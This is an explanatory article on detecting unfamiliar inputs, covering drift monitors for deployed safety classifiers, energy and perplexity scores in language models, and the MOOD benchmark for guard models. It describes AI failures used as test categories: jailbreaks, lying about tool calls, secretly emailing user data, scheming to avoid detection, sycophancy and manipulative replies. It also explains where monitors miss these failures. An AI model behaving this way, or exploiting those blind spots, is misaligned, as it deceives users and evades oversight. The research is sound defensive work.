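An estimate within two points would be good enough to decide whether an image classifier needs attention, but on the hardest text collection the error was 8.42 points. Peng and colleagues give a theorem linking MDE to the classification loss. It assumes a temperature close to zero, but the method worked best at a temperature of 1, so the support for MDE comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

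A score that mostly measures label uncertainty suits this task, because the aim is to estimate mistakes on known classes. The method assumes that the new batch has the same classes as the training data, so it cannot account for new ones such as bicycles. It also became much less accurate when the rarest class had at most a fifth as many images as the most common one. The straight line comes from artificial distortions, so developers have to assume that real shifts will follow it too.

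### Monitoring safety classifiers

A safety classifier estimates the probability that a prompt sent to a language model is unsafe. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a KS monitor on four such classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The monitor compared the classifier's last 100 or 200 probabilities with a fixed reference sample from the start of the stream.

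Such a monitor repeats its test after every prompt, on overlapping windows, so the usual critical values for a single KS test don't apply. Leong instead ran 50 streams of harmless prompts through the monitor, recorded the largest gap in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of these gaps. This accounts for the repeated testing only in streams of similar length, and 50 streams give only a rough estimate of the 97th percentile.

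Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A detection counted as validated only if the alarm came after the change and a matching stream with no change produced no alarm. The monitor's detections were validated in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms.

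With a window of 100, validated alarms came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change. The delay depended on the combination of classifier and shift. A shift to paraphrased prompts took about 28 prompts to detect with a DeBERTa classifier and 86 with ShieldGemma, but one kind of adversarial prompt took longer to detect with DeBERTa. Delays measured on someone else's classifier could therefore mislead a team.

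The constructed shifts were large, switching abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Even a perfect safety classifier would have set off the alarm by correctly raising its scores. Leong did not measure whether accuracy fell, so the 86.8% is the rate at which the monitor detected a change in the mix of prompts, and is weak evidence of how well it would detect a failing classifier.

Smaller changes were harder to detect. When only some of the new prompts came from the shifted source, the KS monitor detected 80% of the shifts only if those prompts made up at least 20% of the traffic. In a simulation, CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a shift when those prompts made up just 4% of the traffic, but it took about 930 prompts to do so.

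To test the monitors on realistic traffic, Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, and ran them through the DeBERTa classifier. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% because each kind of harmless prompt has a slightly different distribution of scores. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed prompts lowered the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM's false-alarm rate approached 100% in one run of this experiment but barely changed in another.

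These rates are per stream, not per prompt. In the main experiment, false-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% per stream of 500 prompts, depending on the classifier. At those rates, a million prompts would produce at least 40 to 190 false alarms, compared with 49,950 in the single-input example. Pooling prompts greatly reduces false alarms, but the monitor can no longer identify which prompt caused an alarm.

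Leong recommends updating the reference sample over time when traffic changes slowly. This stops harmless drift from setting off the alarm, but the reference will also come to include slow, harmful shifts, so the alarm can miss them.

### What safety assurance requires

To argue that a system is acceptably safe, safety engineers usually write a safety case, a structured argument backed by documented evidence. The argument applies only under stated operating conditions, such as a certain kind of road and weather. An OOD monitor is one way to detect that a system has left those conditions.

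Hodge and colleagues advise developers to write measurable requirements for the monitor at the start of a project. Engineers can test whether a monitor stays below a maximum false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, but not whether it is "a robust OOD detector." Given the base-rate calculation, it also makes sense to limit false alarms per hour of operation, since a false-positive rate that looks small on a benchmark can still produce enough alarms to overwhelm an operator.

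They also want monitors to cover both single inputs and gradual changes in the whole stream. For example, the lights in a warehouse may fail suddenly, while the plants around an agricultural robot change over weeks.

Each alarm needs a planned response. The system might ask a human operator to step in or switch to a safe mode with reduced performance. If the shift lasts, developers may have to retrain the classifier and the detector and revise the safety case. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Sending a flagged frame to an engineer for later review does little harm, but a car that braked at every false alarm would create a new hazard.

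A single score is little help in choosing how to respond to an alarm. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested several scores, including energy, on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The scores separated familiar images from several kinds of unfamiliar ones well, but overlapped heavily among new classes, altered photographs and handwritten digits. A noisy image might need cleaning and a new class might require retraining, yet both can produce the same energy. Developers therefore need other evidence, such as the sensor's fault reports or a person's judgement, to decide what to do.

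Hodge and colleagues also warn against treating a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A monitor that is right 99% of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1%, so they recommend redundant monitoring. Conversely, a system may handle an unfamiliar input well, although its safety case can no longer guarantee that. Most research examines how OOD inputs affect the classifier, and much less examines how they affect the behaviour of the whole vehicle or robot. People can also craft inputs to manipulate detection scores, so developers should not rely on them alone where someone has a reason to evade the monitor.

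The main reference on AI safety for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers safety-related systems that use AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds, and addresses the risk of unsafe behaviour by the vehicle as a whole. It describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk, but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. The August 2024 draft has a section on metrics, measurements and threshold design. According to the trade outlet All About Industries, the standard treats runtime safeguards and operational monitoring as part of the evidence for safety, alongside requirements, datasets and test results. A manufacturer would therefore need to justify its choice of threshold and response for its vehicle, and an AUROC from a public benchmark would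 be only a small part of that argument.

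## Language models: energy, perplexity and unfamiliar failures

A language model is a classifier over the next token, so the log-sum-exp of its logits can be read as the log of an implied density. A language model also assigns an exact probability to every text, whereas an image classifier assigns none to images. The implied density and this probability can give different estimates of how familiar a text is.

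### Log-sum-exp and perplexity

Write s for the text so far, fₓ(s) for the logit of the next token x, and L(s) for the log-sum-exp of all the logits. Then

log p(x | s) = fₓ(s) − L(s)

Adding up the log-probabilities a language model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it, gives the log-probability of the whole text. If texts have a maximum length and finish with an end marker, the probabilities of all possible texts sum to 1, so there is no unknown partition function. Perplexity is the exponential of minus the average log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicted the tokens about as well as if each had been one of ten equally likely options, so high perplexity suggests unfamiliar text.

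Suppose a toy model knows only three tokens: "red", "green" and an end marker. The table follows it through the text "red green".

| Text so far | Logits for red, green, end | Next token | Its probability | L(s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (nothing) | 4, 2, 1 | red | 0.844 | 4.17 |
| red | 1, 5, 0 | green | 0.976 | 5.02 |
| red green | 0, 1, 3 | end | 0.844 | 3.17 |

The text has a probability of 0.844 × 0.976 × 0.844 ≈ 0.695 and a perplexity of 1.13. The average log-sum-exp is 4.12. Adding 10 to all three logits in the second row raises this average to 7.45 but leaves the model's predictions and the perplexity unchanged. This is the shift freedom again, and a different constant can be added to the logits after each possible beginning of a text.

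Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, work out what the log-sum-exp does represent. They compare a language model, which scores one token at a time, with an energy-based model that gives each complete response a single score R and a probability proportional to exp(R). They prove that one can convert either model into the other exactly. To get R from a language model, give each token the score

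r(s, x) = fₓ(s) − L(s followed by x)

and add up these scores. The end marker's score is just its logit. In the example, the scores are −1.02, 1.83 and 3, so R is 3.81. Subtracting the first log-sum-exp, 4.17, gives −0.36, which is the log of 0.695.

In this conversion, the log-sum-exp after a prompt equals the log of the sum of exp(R) over every possible response. It therefore summarises the scores of the possible responses and does not measure how common the prompt is. Adding a constant to all the logits at one position still leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 10 to every logit after "red" lowers the score of "red" by 10 and raises the next token's score by 10, so R stays the same. Adding 10 to every logit immediately after the prompt raises R by 10 for every response. Blondel and colleagues checked their theory on tiny synthetic language models and ran no detection experiments.

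*Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) defines an energy from the softmax's "extra degree of freedom" and trains it alongside the usual predictions, to make the output more coherent rather than to detect distribution shift.

Adding a constant to all the logits does not change perplexity, but a normalised probability can still be a poor sign of novelty, as it was with the image models. Perplexity also depends on the language model's training data. A model trained on much of the web may assign low perplexity to a text even if nothing like it appears in the data used to train a particular safety classifier.

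### Raw logits and wrong answers

Most work that treats a language model's logits as energies aims to detect wrong answers. As with image classifiers, this is a different task from detecting unfamiliar inputs.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness of semantic entropy, an established method that samples several answers to one question, groups them by meaning, and measures how evenly the model's probability is spread over the groups. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero and the method treats the answer as reliable. But language models often repeat the same mistake, and in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

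Their replacement method samples and groups answers in the same way, then scores each group by its raw logits. For each answer, it averages the negative logits of the tokens. It then sums these averages within the group and divides by the total number of answers sampled. The result is the group's energy, and a group with low energy counts as reliable. The table gives AUROCs (in per cent) for telling correct answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions, and CSQA, a set of Chinese factual questions.

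| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic energy | Semantic energy, unanimous answers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | CSQA | 71.6 | 76.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 69.6 | 74.8 | 62.1 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | CSQA | 77.4 | 80.2 | 58.9 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 75.1 | 81.0 | 65.8 |

The improvement is consistent but modest. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, semantic energy still accepts between 64% and 75% of the wrong ones.

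The source of the improvement is also unclear. A token's logit equals its log-probability plus L(s), so the score mixes the model's confidence with the shift common to all the logits. Semantic entropy was the only baseline in these tests. It is always zero on unanimous answers, which gives it an AUROC of exactly 50, so any informative score would beat it there. The average log-probability of the same tokens would have been a more useful baseline, because it leaves out only L(s).

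The derivation assumes that the normalising sum is the same at every token, which training does not ensure. Ma and colleagues concede that logits are not strictly energies and behave like them only because of how developers initialise and regularise the network. They attribute this to cross-entropy being unaffected by the scale of the logits. Strictly, it is unaffected by adding the same constant to every logit, but doubling every logit would change the loss.

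### Spilled energy

In *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026) use the score r(s, x) itself as a detector. They argue that a token's logit and the log-sum-exp at the next step both represent the log-density of the same text, so the two should be equal. They call any difference spilled energy and treat it as a sign of error.

The conversion by Blondel and colleagues uses the same formula, and there the difference can take any value even in a good model. One can remove spilled energy from any language model without changing its output by shifting the logits after each beginning s until their log-sum-exp, L(s), equals the log-probability of s. Each token's logit then equals the log-probability of the text extended by that token, which is also the next log-sum-exp, so the spilled energy is zero in both right and wrong answers. The mathematics therefore gives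 no reason to expect spilled energy to reveal mistakes, and any evidence that it does must come from experiments.

The results are fairly encouraging. Minut and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral on nine datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. Spilled energy averaged an AUROC of 73.3, compared with 67.2 for the better of two versions of the log-sum-exp and 56.1 for the raw logit. Classifiers trained on the model's activations averaged 63.7 on datasets they had not been trained on, but usually scored highest on their own dataset. For example, with the instruction-tuned Llama 3, the film-review classifier scored 96 on new film reviews, while spilled energy scored 48.

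The method also requires locating the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Rome" in a sentence about the capital of Italy. Restricting the score to these tokens improved its AUROC by about 24%. Outside the answer, the score produces false alarms on punctuation and on the first words of sentences, where many continuations are plausible. The main comparison leaves out the probability of the answer tokens, so it does not show how much spilled energy adds beyond ordinary confidence.

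The results for the log-sum-exp alone are less reassuring. On Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that also produced one of the worst results for label uncertainty, one version of the score had an AUROC of 89.9 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 and 10.9 for the base model. The same score therefore usually ranked inputs correctly for the instruction-tuned model but in the wrong order for the base model. One would expect such instability because the training loss does not constrain the log-sum-exp.

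*Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) uses the energy score to choose words rather than to raise an alarm. It computes the score at each layer of a model that describes images and takes the next word from the layer with the lowest energy, to make the model less likely to mention objects that are not in the image.

### Training the energy of a text classifier

An earlier project came closer to a density for text. He, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models*, adapted JEM to sentence classifiers. JEM's sampler changes its inputs in small steps, which is impossible with discrete words, so they used noise contrastive estimation instead. This method trains the energy to tell real sentences from artificial ones. The artificial sentences came from GPT-2, an early language model, which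 rewrote training sentences after the researchers had hidden 40% of the words. (An earlier attempt, in which GPT-2 wrote freely, produced sentences that were too easy to spot.)

One version trained the log-sum-exp of the classifier's logits. Because the method divides out GPT-2's probability, the ideal log-sum-exp is the log of the density ratio between real sentences and sentences generated by GPT-2. This training is therefore a text counterpart of training on outliers, with the generated sentences as the outliers.

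The researchers measured calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy. Across nine test sets, the average gap fell from 0.102 to 0.063, with almost no change in accuracy. They suggested that the classifier might become more cautious when an input is out-of-distribution. On film reviews, sentences with higher energy got less confident predictions, and for one of them the top probability fell from 0.994 to 0.655. But the pattern did not appear on every dataset, and He and colleagues did not test whether energy could detect unfamiliar text.

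### MOOD: a test with unfamiliar failures

A guard model is a safety classifier for conversations between a user and an AI assistant. Guard models can fail on kinds of misbehaviour that their developers did not foresee. This weakness is hard to measure because existing guard models were trained on so much safety data that few known kinds of misbehaviour are missing from it.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, got round this by training their own guard models on a deliberately narrow dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe for this purpose, and seven test sets of failures that the training data leave out:

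- Jailbreaks, for example a harmful request written in a simple cipher.
- Tool-call lies, in which the assistant reports that a function call succeeded when it failed, or pretends to have a tool that does not exist.
- Hidden tool calls, such as secretly emailing the user's data to someone.
- Insecure code, which the assistant supplies without a warning.
- Scheming, in which the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful plan and an intention to avoid detection.
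- Extreme flattery of the user, or sycophancy.
- Controlling replies, which subtly push the user towards harmful actions.

A language model checked samples for the defining feature of each failure. It found the feature in at least 92.8% of each test set and at most 7.8% of the training conversations. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the checker. The failures are new to the guard's training, but the pretrained language model underneath may well have been trained on web text about jailbreaks.

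Each monitor has a threshold that flags 1% of familiar safe conversations. A monitor's recall is the share of unsafe conversations it flags at that threshold. These monitors work on one conversation at a time, unlike the stream monitor for safety classifiers in the previous section.

### Four kinds of detector

The researchers added four kinds of OOD detector to the guard model.

An ensemble method trains five guard models and uses the highest of their scores. If their scores for an unfamiliar conversation differ, at least one may be high enough to flag it.

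The perplexity detector is a language model fine-tuned to predict safe conversations, including the user's messages. Its score is the average perplexity per token.

The Mahalanobis detector uses the guard model's activations. It takes the vector h in the last hidden layer at the final token of each safe training conversation, and fits a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to these vectors. The squared distance of a new conversation is

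d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The fitted distribution gives an explicit density over activations, with log-density equal to −d²/2 plus a constant. The guard model's activations at the final token worked best, while the original pretrained model's activations at the same token added almost nothing to the guard's recall.

The remaining detector is an instruction-tuned language model, which rates in words how certain it is that a conversation meets a set of written principles.

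The researchers combine a detector with the guard model by adding λ times the detector's score to the guard's score. They choose the largest λ that does not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the choice uses no examples of the held-out failures.

The table gives recall, in per cent, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

| Conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
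| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Tool-call lies | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling replies | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |

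Feng and colleagues report that the detectors raise average recall from 39% to 45%, but this average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven held-out failures alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%, a slightly larger gain.

The other two kinds of detector were less effective. The ensemble's average was 37.1%, slightly worse than a single guard, because its five members gave nearly the same answers. Adding the instruction-tuned model's certainty gave 41.2%.

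The gain from OOD detection also shrinks at stricter thresholds. When the monitors are allowed to flag at most 0.5% of safe conversations, adding perplexity, Mahalanobis distance or both improves the average by only 1.2 to 2.3 points.

### Detectors against larger guard models

With Qwen2.5, another family of language models, a guard with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 29.3%. Adding both detectors raised this to 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard with 32 billion parameters and no detector. The claim that OOD detection helps more than a guard model 20 times the size is based on this comparison.

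The comparison does not hold for Gemma 2. The smallest guard with both detectors reached 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the largest guard alone. Adding both detectors to the largest guard gained only 0.4 points, although adding Mahalanobis distance alone gained 2.6. The researchers suspect that they trained the largest Gemma model with unsuitable settings.

More varied training data is another alternative to a detector. Feng and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B guards on six of the seven failures and tested each on the one left out. Recall reached 81.6% on scheming and 40.7% on hidden tool calls, far above anything the detectors achieved, but stayed at 1.9% on insecure code. The average over the seven failures was about 52%. Some of the improvement comes from similarities between the test sets, since training on one kind of tool deception helps with the other. A developer who can collect examples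 of several failures should probably train on them first and use OOD detection for the remaining failures.

### Why some failures go unnoticed

Perplexity works as a detector when much of the text is unusual. A sycophantic reply is full of extravagant praise, which makes many of its tokens improbable. A tool-call lie may consist of a few ordinary words, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them. In a conversation of 500 tokens, five tokens that are each about 150 times less likely than usual raise the perplexity by only 5%.

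The Mahalanobis distance can flag a conversation only if the guard model's activations differ from those of safe training conversations. When the researchers plotted the activations of the largest Qwen guard in two dimensions, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophancy and controlling replies also lay along it, while tool deception and insecure code lay further away. Adding the distance gave the largest relative gains on the failures far from the line. But these gains started from a very low baseline, and recall on insecure code rose only from 0.0% to 3.2%. Feng and colleagues note that a network can lose distinctions that its training did not require, as happened with the image classifiers.

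Monitors can flag harmless text much more often than harmful text. The benchmark includes 500 safe conversations translated into Swahili, which the monitors should accept. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false-alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. The Gemma monitor with the Mahalanobis distance caught 1.8% of the insecure code. A change of language is only a covariate shift, but it affects the activations far more than a security hole in a program does.

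Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut the false alarms to 7.6% and left the average recall at 44.8%. This repair is easy once someone has noticed the problem. However, the benchmark has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it cannot be used to check whether the repaired detector would accept those too.

### What MOOD leaves untested

None of the monitors in MOOD uses an energy score computed from logits. The successful detectors fit explicit densities to examples of safe conversations, one over activations and one over text. Their results are therefore evidence for fitting a density to familiar data, but not for deriving one from the logits of a classifier that wasn't trained to model density.

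The guard model's own energy would probably add little. The guard has only two classes, so if its mean logit were constant, energy would rank inputs exactly as softmax confidence does. Among conversations the guard judges safe, those it is least confident about are the ones it gives the highest probability of being unsafe. Its threshold already flags these first, so energy would not help catch a tool-call lie that the guard confidently accepts.

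It is less clear whether the next-token log-sum-exp, L(s), is useful for detection. The perplexity detector already computes it at every token, so researchers could average it over each conversation and compare its recall with that of perplexity, with little extra computation. They would need to repeat the test on models trained with different optimisers, because Adam and SGD leave different common shifts in the logits. If the log-sum-exp caught failures that perplexity missed, regardless of optimiser, that would be the first good evidence that a language model's implied density contains information its text probabilities do not.
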